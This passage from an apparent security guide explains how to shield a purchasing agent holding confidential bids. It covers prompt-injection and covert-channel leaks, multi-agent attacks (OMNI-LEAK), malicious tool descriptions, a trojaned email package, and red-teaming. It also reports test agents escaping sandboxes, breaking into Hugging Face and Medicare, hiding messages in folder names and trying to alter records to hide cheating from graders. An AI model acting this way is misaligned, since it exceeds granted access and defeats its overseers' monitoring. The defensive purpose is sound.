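Seip and colleagues also dispute the view of Costa and colleagues at Microsoft that a single yes-or-no answer is unlikely to cause a successful attack. They argue that it can be enough to send the planner down a harmful branch of its plan. Suppose the planner asks whether an email says the part is out of production, and plans to order the supplier's more expensive replacement if the answer is yes. A false yes can't add an instruction to the plan, but it can trigger the purchase already in it. An operator should check what happens on each branch if the answer is a lie.

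Their own system, SA-CUA, is for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where trusted buttons and strangers' text appear side by side. Its planner sees only the areas of the screen that outsiders can't write to. In one set of tests with the model Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks, while a version of CaMeL for screens completed 18.5%. No attack on SA-CUA succeeded. SA-CUA completed more tasks because its planner can see more of the screen and verify values without asking a person. Someone still has to list the trusted websites and contacts, and the system doesn't protect against a trusted site that an attacker has broken into.

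### Secrets in choices and delays

An agent can also leak a secret through what it chooses to do, even if no message contains the secret. Suppose planted text tells the agent to open one of 32 pages in a supplier's online catalogue, depending on the lowest competing bid. The supplier can see in its server's records which page the agent opened. A choice among n options can carry

log₂ n

bits of information, so 32 pages carry 5 bits. If the supplier already knows that the lowest bid is a whole number of dollars from $70 to $101, a single visit reveals it exactly.

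The labels can stop this if the software treats a web address as data sent to the site's owner. If a model that had seen the bids chose the address, the software blocks the request because the supplier isn't allowed to see that choice. Meta suggests a stricter limit for its example of a travel assistant, which may open only addresses that a trusted source returned, not ones it constructed itself.

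Even then, an observer may learn something from which tool calls the agent makes and in what order. If the agent contacts a supplier only when that supplier's bid is above the lowest one, the contact reveals that someone bid less. Costa and colleagues guarantee only what they call explicit secrecy, which covers data that flows directly into a tool call. Preventing every such leak would essentially mean banning all calls an outsider can observe once the agent has read a secret, which they consider too restrictive.

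Their guarantee also doesn't cover timing. If a fooled agent could answer each email after either one hour or two, the delay before each reply could leak one bit, and five replies could leak as much as the choice of catalogue page.

The manufacturer can make these channels much less useful. It can fetch suppliers' catalogue pages before the agent opens any bids, send all replies at fixed times, and contact every supplier at each stage, whatever the bids are. These measures slow the process somewhat, but they are worthwhile for a secret as small as a price. A design file would take far too long to leak through email delays.

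### When one agent persuades the others

Many companies divide work among specialized agents. A coordinating agent takes the user's request, gives each of the others a task and combines their answers. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted text could spread through such a group.

Their system had a coordinator, a database agent and an agent that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' Social Security numbers. Only privileged users could reach the private table. When anyone else used the system, the database agent couldn't see that the table existed.

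The attacker planted text in a department name in the public table. When a privileged user later asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark worked in, the database agent read the planted text and retrieved the private numbers. It then told the coordinator to send them to an outside address, and the coordinator passed the job to the email agent. The access rules worked correctly throughout, because the user was allowed to see the private table.

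The researchers wrote ten attacks and ran each many times. They counted a run as a success only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. The table gives the results when the attacker didn't know how the database was organized.

| Model | Average number of user requests per successful theft |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | No thefts |
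| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts |

o4-mini also leaked data when the attacks included details of the database, about once in 500 requests on the smallest one. Naik and colleagues point out that even this rate could expose the data within five days in a company of 100 people.

A strong coordinator didn't protect a weak database agent. When GPT-4.1-mini ran the database and Claude Sonnet 4 coordinated, attacks succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 requests. GPT-4.1-mini had rephrased the planted instruction, so Sonnet 4 didn't detect it. Sonnet 4 was also less reliable when the attack called for copying the numbers into the public table instead of emailing them. A company could miss both weaknesses if it tests its agents one at a time or tests only one way of leaking data.

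These models date from 2025, but the same route would work against the manufacturer if a supplier's product description fooled the agent that searches the parts database. Blocking it requires labels that travel with the data from one agent to the next. The Social Security numbers would then still carry a list of permitted readers when they reached the email agent, and the outside address wouldn't be on that list.

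The check also has to run whether or not a model triggers it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) puts the check in software that intercepts every call to write or share data. The software looks at the records the agent has read as well as the outgoing text, so it can catch paraphrases and coded references. The paper criticizes FIDES for leaving enforcement to the language model, which seems unfair, since FIDES checks each proposed call in ordinary code before running it. But operators can still usefully ask of any product whether a fooled model could skip the check.

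Other recent work addresses how to write the rules. *SPA*, which covers agents that keep working across requests, warns that detailed rules for each tool protect a company only if every rule is correct and complete. *APPA* (2026) lets each tool carry labels that specify who may receive its data, how trusted its inputs must be, and which steps must already have succeeded. A purchasing tool could require a successful price check, for instance. *APPA* can also work with unlabeled tools, so a company could introduce the rules gradually.

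### Approvals that people still read

When a rule blocks something the agent needs to do, the software can hold the action until a person decides, as it does with disclosures to suppliers. But if it asks for approval too often, people start approving requests without reading them. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

Kolluri and colleagues measured how much labels can reduce the number of approval requests. They compared four agents on AgentDojo tasks using the model o3-mini. One asked for approval before every action with consequences, while the other three asked only when an action failed a label check.

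| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59% |

PRUDENTIA does better partly because it gives the planner the rules, so the planner can avoid steps that the software would block. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 compared with 37) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73% compared with 76%).

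PRUDENTIA can also have a person approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can read it once and mark it as trusted, and the agent then does all ten without further approval. This saves nine requests but makes the single approval much more important, because if an employee misses one planted sentence in a long supplier email, the agent can act on that sentence as trusted.

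Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the same shortcut for secrets. A person has to approve each message separately, because whether a company should release confidential data depends on the situation. Their security results also assume that this person will notice and reject an attack, so the wording of the request matters. They suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't alter. For the blocked reply to supplier A, the screen could read "Recipient: A. Draft based on confidential bids from B, C, D and E." An employee would be much less likely to approve that by mistake than a polite email with four numbers in its last paragraph.

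Users and vendors also loosen the rules to save time. In 2026 Willison noted that Anthropic had made "auto mode", which asks the user for permission less often, the default in its coding agent Claude Code for several types of subscription. This may be reasonable for a programmer working on public code, but it would be risky in a session that contains suppliers' bids, so an operator should check the agent's settings after every update.

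The manufacturer can let employees relax the rules for agents that hold no secrets. For the purchasing agent, only security staff should be able to change the labels, the list of permitted recipients or the requirement for approval, and the software should record every change. The manufacturer should also monitor how many approval requests buyers receive. If buyers approve nearly everything within seconds, it should redesign the task to trigger fewer checks, for example by having the agent draft the reply to each supplier without access to the other bids.

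## Setting identities, permissions and limits on outside tools

Label checks and approvals work only if the software knows which agent is making a request and what that agent may do. The manufacturer should first give each agent its own identity and access tokens with narrow permissions, then limit what the agent can pass on to other agents and where it can connect.

### Giving each agent its own identity

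The quickest way to deploy an agent is to let it log in as an employee. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, says that people commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents. The agent can then reach everything the employee can, and the logs don't show which of them acted. The company also can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical attack on a procurement agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like a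 trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing all agents in a registry, and refusing requests from unlisted agents. Someone should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. The purchasing agent's entry could name the responsible buyer, the current order, the tools it may use and the date its access ends. An identity shows which agent sent a request but not whether that agent is still working for the company, since an agent that a rival has turned keeps its keys.

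### Issuing narrow tokens that expire

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The thieves in the Salesloft Drift case relied on this. NIST says that companies often leave tokens and keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

A token for the purchasing agent should specify which records it opens, which actions it permits and which service accepts it. It should expire when the task ends. The manufacturer can also tie the token to a private key that stays on the agent's machine. The sender must then prove with each request that it has the key, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it, though one who controls the machine still could.

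Services should check permissions at every request. In another of the agencies' invented cases, a customer support agent relies on permissions checked at startup, and an attacker uses them to reach account functions that should have required a new check. If the manufacturer cancels an order, its agent's next request to open the bids should be refused.

NIST also warns about a feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The feature lets an agent ask its user for more information, which could include a password. Employees should never give an agent a password, even if the request looks reasonable.

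### Passing on less access, never more

When one agent starts another to do part of a job, the second agent should get only the access that the first can pass on and that the job requires:

access(sub-agent) = access(caller) ∩ access(task)

Suppose the purchasing agent can pass on access to the part specification, the five bids and the suppliers' emails. It starts a sub-agent to answer supplier A, which requires only the specification, A's bid and A's emails. A planted sentence then makes the sub-agent request the design file and supplier B's bid. The service that issues tokens denies access to the design file because the purchasing agent has no access to it, and to B's bid because the task doesn't require it.

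Employees should decide in advance what access each kind of task requires. If the purchasing agent made that decision, and a rival had compromised it, it could pass on all the access it had. The right to pass on access can also be separate from the right to read, so a planning agent can give a sub-agent access to the bids without being able to open them itself.

The rule also has to cover requests to agents with broader permissions. Suppose the manufacturer has an engineering agent that can open the design file, and the sub-agent asks it for a drawing. The engineering agent should handle that request with the sub-agent's permissions, not its own. This resembles Hardy's solution for the compiler, in which permission to use a file came with the request.

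The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a way to enforce this. Each delegation carries a signed record of who authorized whom, when and for what, and permissions can only narrow along the chain. Any server can check the records without contacting a central registry. But a server that does so may accept a token the company has just canceled, so tokens still need to expire quickly.

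### Limiting outgoing connections

An agent may do things online that nobody authorized, even if no outsider has compromised it. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet. These included an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to persuade a project's maintainer to approve a change. The test environment gave the agents more access than they were meant to use, so they didn't have to escape from it.

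The manufacturer should run each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks, and allow connections only to a list of approved addresses. The network must enforce the list, because an agent under a rival's control could ignore a list in its system prompt.

The list should restrict internal addresses as well. Unit 42 built an investment assistant in each of two agent frameworks and ran the same nine attacks on both versions. In one attack, the assistant's web reader opened a private server on the company's internal network. In another, its tool for running code fetched an access token from an internal service that supplies tokens to programs on a cloud machine. Unit 42 blamed most of the weaknesses on unsafe design and settings rather than on the frameworks.

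Data can still leak through an approved address, as it did in the EchoLeak attack. The purchasing agent has a more basic problem, because the supplier that wants its secrets is an approved contact. An agent that reads all five bids should therefore have no outside connections. The sandbox should also block direct lookups of internet addresses, because an attacker can hide data in the name the agent looks up.

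### The purchasing agent's permissions

Following these rules, the manufacturer could divide the purchasing agent's work like this:

| Part of the system | May read | May do | May connect to | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | The buyer's request | Start the agents below and pass on access to this order's files | Internal services | When the buyer closes the task |
| Comparing agent | Specification, five bids | Report to the buyer | Internal services | After the report, or 15 minutes |
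| Agent that answers supplier A | Specification, A's bid and emails | Draft a reply to A | Internal services | After the draft, or 15 minutes |
| Sending program | Drafts that have passed the checks | Send them to addresses on the supplier list | Mail server | When the order is complete |
| Price program | Price ceiling, submitted offers | Answer "accept" or "refuse" | Offer form | When the order is complete |

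Each of the other four suppliers has its own answering agent. "Internal services" includes a model on the manufacturer's own computers. If another company hosts the model, the manufacturer has to approve that connection too. No part of the system can open the design file, change its own permissions or edit the logs.

The next table compares a token stolen from this system with one stolen from a system in which the agent uses the buyer's account. It assumes that the buyer's account can open the design file. The second token, which gives broader access, lasts 365 days, like those exposed at Bain.

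| | Broad token | Narrow token for answering supplier A |
|---|---|---|
| What it opens | The buyer's mailbox, shared files and purchasing software | The specification, A's bid and A's emails |
| How long it works | 365 days | 15 minutes |
| Where it works | Any computer | Only with the agent's private key |
| What A would learn | The ceiling, four other bids, the design and notes on earlier deals | Nothing new |
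| What B would learn | The ceiling, four other bids, the design and notes on earlier deals | A's bid and emails |
| What the thief could change | Orders, and emails sent in the buyer's name | Drafts to A |

A thief who steals a token at a random point in its lifetime can use it for half that lifetime on average, or about six months for the broad token and seven and a half minutes for the narrow one.

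The comparing agent's token is more useful to a thief because it gives access to all five bids. The manufacturer can't narrow that access further without preventing the comparison, so it should make sure the token works only inside the manufacturer's own network.

### The Chinese Wall rule

Fixed permissions don't suit every company. A consultancy may let any employee work for any client, as long as nobody works for two competitors. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), David Brewer and Michael Nash turned this custom, common in financial firms, into a rule that a computer can enforce. Workers can start with any client's files, but once they have read one client's secrets, they can't open the files of that client's competitors.

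The rule puts each client's files in a separate set and groups competing clients into a conflict class. A worker may open a file if, for every file the worker has already read, one of these is true:

- Both files belong to the same client.
- The two clients are in different conflict classes.

Suppose a consultancy advises two competing food companies, Northfield and Eastlake, and a shipping company, Harbor. One worker makes these requests in order:

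| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Northfield's prices | Allow | The worker has read nothing yet |
| Read Harbor's freight rates | Allow | Harbor is in another market |
| Read Eastlake's prices | Refuse | Eastlake competes with Northfield |
| Copy Northfield's prices into Harbor's file | Refuse | A worker assigned to Eastlake may be able to read Harbor's file |

The last request shows why Brewer and Nash also needed a rule for writing. Without one, two workers could each obey the reading rule and still carry Northfield's secrets to Eastlake through Harbor's file. Their writing rule lets a worker write to a client's file only if the worker can't read any other client's confidential data, unless that data is disguised well enough to hide which client it came from.

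Two workers can read all three clients' files if one reads Northfield's and Harbor's and the other reads Eastlake's. But a worker who has read both Northfield's and Harbor's files can't write to either client's files, so the consultancy needs three workers to write reports for all three clients. Using three people would be expensive, but the consultancy can start a separate agent for each client.

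Someone has to keep the conflict classes up to date. If Harbor buys a food company, an agent that has read both Harbor's and Northfield's files will have read the secrets of two competitors.

### When the worker is an agent

Unlike a person, who can't forget a client's secrets on request, an agent can start again with an empty context. The rule should therefore depend on what information an agent can access, not on its name. A new session that can't retrieve anything from Northfield's work can safely be assigned to Eastlake, even if it uses the same model.

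Shared memory breaks this separation. If an agent saves a note about Northfield's discounts and an agent working for Eastlake can search the same notes, the two are effectively one worker. The consultancy needs a separate memory and document index for each client. It also shouldn't train a model on one client's conversations and then use that model for a competitor.

Caches, which store results so that software doesn't have to compute them again, are easier to miss. Suppose an analyst on the Northfield project asks what discount supermarkets usually expect, and the software saves the answer. If an Eastlake analyst later asks a similar question, the software might return the saved answer, including Northfield's figures. If clients share a cache of processed text, an unusually fast reply may also reveal that another client has already sent the same text.

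Sub-agents can also get around the rule. A coordinating agent might send one sub-agent to read Northfield's files and another to read Eastlake's. Each obeys the rule, but if both report back, the coordinator has both clients' secrets. To prevent this, the software has to record everything a sub-agent read in the history of the agent that receives its report.

The manufacturer can't apply the rule everywhere, because the agent that compares bids has to read all five. But it can apply the rule to the agents that reply to suppliers, so that the agent writing to supplier A has never seen a bid from supplier B.

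### Tools that ask for too much

Outside tools can get around careful permissions because agents send them information as part of normal work. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool's name and description could make an agent hand over its context. The description presented the tool as a standard part of the work and as needing full information to give correct results. It contained no obvious malicious command.

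The researchers trained a small model to write such descriptions. They created 800 simulated users, each with a request, a conversation history and three to five ordinary tools. The model earned a higher reward when the agent chose the malicious tool and copied more of the context into its request. The researchers then tested the descriptions on 200 new users.

| Information targeted | How often the agent chose the malicious tool | What it then handed over |
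|---|---|---|
| User's request | 92% | Nearly exact copies |
| Conversation history | 89% | Copies scoring 0.85 out of 1 for word-for-word similarity |
| List of other tools | 86% | 65% of the tool names, on average |

These results are for the model the researchers trained the attack against. Six other models chose the tool 56% to 85% of the time. In a separate test with 20 tools, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 22 of 100 cases. The rate may be lower because the model is more resistant or because there were more tools to choose from, which also weakened the attack in the main experiments.

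Four detectors, including one designed for MCP tools, missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions. Models trained to resist prompt injection did better. One called StruQ cut the selection rate from 43% to 8% when the target was the user's request. Jia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model becoming worse at using tools, but its rate of choosing the correct tool fell only from 18% to 15%. The original model chose tools so poorly that the test is weak evidence of how this defense would affect a modern agent.

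The experiment assumed that the user had already installed the malicious tool, and it measured what the agent handed over, not an actual theft. The agent usually called this tool first and called no others, so the tool would receive the buyer's request and earlier conversation, but not bids the agent hadn't opened yet.

Jia and colleagues suggest checking what the agent sends to each tool, but warn that strict filters could block information the tools need. Checks based on data labels can help avoid this.

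### A package that copied every email

In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported a malicious package called postmark-mcp. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, but Postmark hadn't published it. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly copied every email to an outside address.

The package could leak email without fooling a model. If the purchasing agent had used it, the agent could have written a proper reply to the right supplier, and the package would have added the extra recipient afterward. A check on the agent's tool call would have found nothing wrong. A list of approved network addresses wouldn't have stopped the copy either, because it went out through Postmark's own service.

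The manufacturer could have caught the change by comparing the new code with the old, or by sending a test email and checking who received it. A review before the first installation would have missed it, because the early versions were clean.

### Checks before installation and at every update

For each tool, skill or software package, the manufacturer can follow these steps:

1. Confirm the publisher through its own website. The agencies behind the joint guidance warn that attackers publish tools under real or similar names.
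2. Read the description and every field the agent would fill in. Reject a tool that asks for the whole conversation or a list of other tools without needing it.
3. Rewrite the description in plain words. The agencies recommend a standard format without persuasive language, which would also remove the text that *ContextLeak* relies on.
4. Review the code and the other packages it installs. Automated scanners help but can miss code that turns malicious only under certain conditions.
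5. Run the tool in a sandbox with false bids, and record every address it contacts and every message it sends.
6. Approve one exact version, store a hash of its code and description, and turn off automatic updates.

The manufacturer should repeat all six steps for each update, concentrating on what changed. An urgent security fix may justify a faster review, but someone should still compare the code and run the test.

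This procedure works less well for a tool that runs on another company's server, because that company can change the code without telling anyone. The manufacturer can check the tool's description before each session and stop if it has changed. It should also assume that the server's owner can keep anything the agent sends.

### What official guidance asks for

None of the main guidance legally requires an ordinary company to follow these procedures. The most detailed advice is in the joint guidance that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced on May 1. Besides separate identities and expiring tokens, the agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, a time limit on every delegation, and isolated agents that can't write to logs.

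In later advice on using agents for cyber defense, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring and a way to halt an agent. It also advised checking outside tools before deployment and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

NIST's main project on agents is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how existing login and permission standards could apply to agents. They also ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that they received over 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*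 (Booth, 2026), and plans a practical guide with worked examples.

NIST has finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens. According to Jadhav (2026) in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, they cover how to issue, verify and cancel tokens.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, lists the top ten risks for agentic applications, including hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, and compromised outside components. A company can use the list to check whether it has overlooked a type of attack, but covering all ten headings doesn't prove that its defenses work. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, is a separate guide to identity.

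| Guidance | Date | Status | Limitation for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list | December 2025 | Final, voluntary | Identifies risks but doesn't certify products |
| Booth and colleagues | February 2026 | Draft for comment | Leaves out external agents from untrusted sources |
| Joint guidance | May 2026 | Final, advice only | Recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
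| Australian advice | July 2026 | Final, advice only | Concerns cyber defense |
| NIST (2026) on tokens | September 2026 | Final recommendations | Addresses federal agencies and cloud providers |

A literal reading of the joint guidance would rule out giving an agent five confidential bids. A manufacturer that shares them anyway should record why it accepts the risk. The gap in NIST's draft also matters because it leaves out outside agents like those of suppliers.

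There is little evidence that companies follow any of this advice. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that current practice often violates basic security principles. NIST's August post describes similar practices, based on public comments and discussions with industry. Neither gives a compliance rate. The closest figure is Zang and colleagues' count of tools with no permissions of their own, which covers tools rather than companies. Before buying an agent, the manufacturer should ask the vendor to show a token's actual permissions and expiry time, and demonstrate that the agent can't open a file outside its task.

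## Testing the defences and noticing a leak

A vendor's demonstration shows that a control works under conditions the vendor chose. Before the purchasing agent handles real bids, the manufacturer should also pay people to attack it as a supplier would, a practice called red-teaming.

### Attacking the agent as a rival would

The test should target a specific secret, such as finding the price ceiling to within $1. If testers are told only to "break the agent", people will argue afterward about whether they did. A tester who guesses at random between $70 and $100 will come within $1 of the ceiling about 7% of the time, so the manufacturer should test a copy of the system that holds false secrets and choose a new ceiling for each trial. The bids and the design file need their own goals, such as obtaining one competitor's price or one drawing.

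Testers also need a budget, because the result applies only to attackers with similar resources. Based on RAND's two lowest grades of attacker, a first test could have $1,000 and several days, and a second could have $10,000 and several weeks. The second budget is more realistic for a ceiling worth up to $125,000.

The testers should know only what a supplier could know. They can read the agent's replies, the part specification and public documents, and they can rent the same model to practise on. They shouldn't see the agent's logs or hear why an attack failed. A second team should also get the system prompt and skill files. If the second team does much better than the first, the defence depends too heavily on keeping those files secret.

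After each failure, the testers should be free to change their approach, such as by rewording a planted sentence, asking a different question, offering a discount or trying a stolen token. The manufacturer should count both single attempts and whole campaigns, each running from the first email until the budget runs out. A defence that blocks 97% of attempts has still failed if every tester eventually learns the ceiling. At the end, each tester should write down their best guess at the secret. Scoring these guesses catches leaks through tone or timing that a search of the agent's emails would miss.

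The manufacturer also has to measure how the defence affects ordinary work, because a defence can prevent leaks by blocking legitimate email too. It can run the same 300 harmless purchases with the defence on and off, and count the failed tasks, blocked messages and requests for approval. If the agent completes 270 purchases without the defence and 240 with it, employees will have to finish 30 more by hand, or 10% of the total.

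The employees who monitor the alarms should not know that a test is under way, so that the testers can record whether anyone notices each theft and how long it takes.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the testers make n attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n it is about

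3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. A true rate above that is possible, but it would produce 300 failures in a row less than 5% of the time.

A supplier can try repeatedly, so a low success rate per attempt may still be too high. The last column shows the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds if the true rate equals the bound.

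| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a theft in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If one attempt succeeds, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if two succeed, it rises to about 6.3/n. One theft in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%. If the manufacturer then fixes the weakness, it has to restart the count with new attacks, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

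The bound assumes that the trials are independent. A vendor could reach 300 by sending ten emails 30 times each. If each email always produced the same result, the test would amount to only ten trials, and the true rate could be as high as 26%. A buyer should ask how many different attacks a vendor used, who wrote them, and whether the writers could change them after a failure.

The bound also covers only the kind of attack tested. Three hundred clean trials with planted emails don't measure the risk from bribes or stolen tokens, and the result may not hold after the vendor changes the model.

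### Why known attacks make a system look too safe

Vendors often test against a published list of attacks, which is cheap and lets buyers compare products. But developers can train their models and filters on the same list. A rival can also read it and will avoid attacks that no longer work.

Suppose a filter blocks all 300 attacks on a public list, while 1% of newly written attacks get through. The formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, but that bound applies only to attacks drawn from the list. A supplier that writes 300 new attacks has a 95% chance of at least one success, and it can then reuse or improve the one that worked. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap between known and new attacks in most of the published defenses they tested.

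The manufacturer can still run a fixed list of tests at every update to check quickly whether an old weakness has returned. It can bring in human testers before the first deployment and after major changes.

### Leaks between agents

A tester who sees only what reaches the supplier can miss data spreading inside the system. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this with 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical task, the agents had access to 29 sensitive facts but needed only three. The researchers ran each task on five models, first with one agent and then with a coordinator and a worker, and collected 4,979 usable records of these runs. They counted a leak whenever an unneeded fact appeared anywhere they checked.

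| Where the fact appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of the three places, two agents | 68.9% |

According to the paper, audits of the final output alone miss 41.7% of violations. But that figure is a share of all runs, the difference between the 68.9% that leaked somewhere and the 27.2% that leaked in the final output. Such an audit would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked.

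Most of these leaks were not thefts. The researchers counted messages between two agents of the same company as leaks, even though they may never reach an outsider, because they give an attacker more places to look. Half of the tasks included an attack. In a comparison of defences that used only tasks without an attack, final outputs leaked more often (48%) than internal channels (31%).

The models tested are also old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B), and current models may leak much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the five, with leaks in 3.3% of final outputs, but its internal channels still leaked in 28.1% of runs.

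The results for filters are less likely to depend on the model. One filter cut leaks in the final output from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31% because it didn't check the internal messages. An auditor who read only the purchasing agent's emails to suppliers could give such a system an excellent score even if the comparing agent was passing all five bids to the agent that writes to supplier A. One planted sentence could then make that agent reveal them.

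### Intrusions by developers' own test agents

In 2026 several AI developers found that agents they were testing had entered other organizations' systems. These were accidents rather than espionage, but they show how long an intrusion can go unnoticed.

The best-documented case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They turned an internal service that supplies software packages into a message board, and later used flaws in the service to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions.

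OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Employees traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders shut it down and fixed the flaws they knew about. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

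The leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The alarms had worked, but nobody had put the evidence together. OpenAI now acknowledges that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that the company's software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. At that point Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

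On July 19, another alarm led OpenAI to investigate its own test agents. It found Hugging Face credentials among their files, reported them on July 20, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI then realized, 23 days after the June alarm, that its agents were probably the intruders.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the agents went from running code in one place to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. A company that checks its alarms once a day could miss an entire attack this fast. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alarms to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

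In October 2026 CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, warned that agents under test had entered live systems at Indian organizations. None of the organizations had detected the access, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026). Each learned of it only after the model's developer found it in an internal review and disclosed it. *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms' Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the agents had read personal and confidential records, helped by exposed credentials, public code and cloud accounts with excessive permissions.

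On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On September 10, it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address for security tips from the public. The agency first learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened, when staff found the email during a daily check of that inbox, about 36 hours after OpenAI sent it. They confirmed the flaw on September 15.

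Accounts differ on how much hacking the agent had to do. Martin (2026) found in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's own code directed visitors to an address that required no login. But OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent made the server carry out instructions and created a small test file on it, which goes beyond opening a public page. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote.

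| Victim | Who noticed first | How | When the victim knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Software linked several security signals | Within five days |
| Indian organizations | The models' developers | Internal reviews | When the developers told them |
| Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | Review of past runs | After 84 days |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. The public cases probably make intrusions look easier to discover than they are, because a rival that steals bids won't tell the victim. Hugging Face also had more than 17,000 events in its log of the attack, whereas a purchasing agent that a rival has turned could reveal the company's maximum price in a single email.

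### What to log

The manufacturer needs records that can connect a secret the agent read with a message it sent later.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted, for which order and with whose permission | An agent working outside its task |
| Every file and record the agent opened | Access to bids it didn't need |
| Every tool call in full, including file names and web addresses | Secrets in an unusual place |
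| Messages between agents and notes saved to memory | Data or planted instructions spreading inside the system |
| The recipients and attachments that the mail server actually handled | A tool that adds a recipient after the agent's call |
| Blocked actions, approvals and the names of approvers | Repeated attempts, or an employee who approves everything |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and tools | Which change came just before the behavior changed |

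File names matter because OpenAI's agents switched to writing messages in the names of folders after the company shut down their first message board. A log of file contents alone would have missed those messages.

The agent must not be able to edit the log, because OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message records to hide cheating from the software that graded them. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on.

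The log can itself leak data, and El Yagoubi and colleagues include logs among the seven places where agents can expose data. The manufacturer can record "opened bid from B, version 2" instead of copying the price. It can keep the full text of outgoing messages in a separate encrypted store that only investigators can open.

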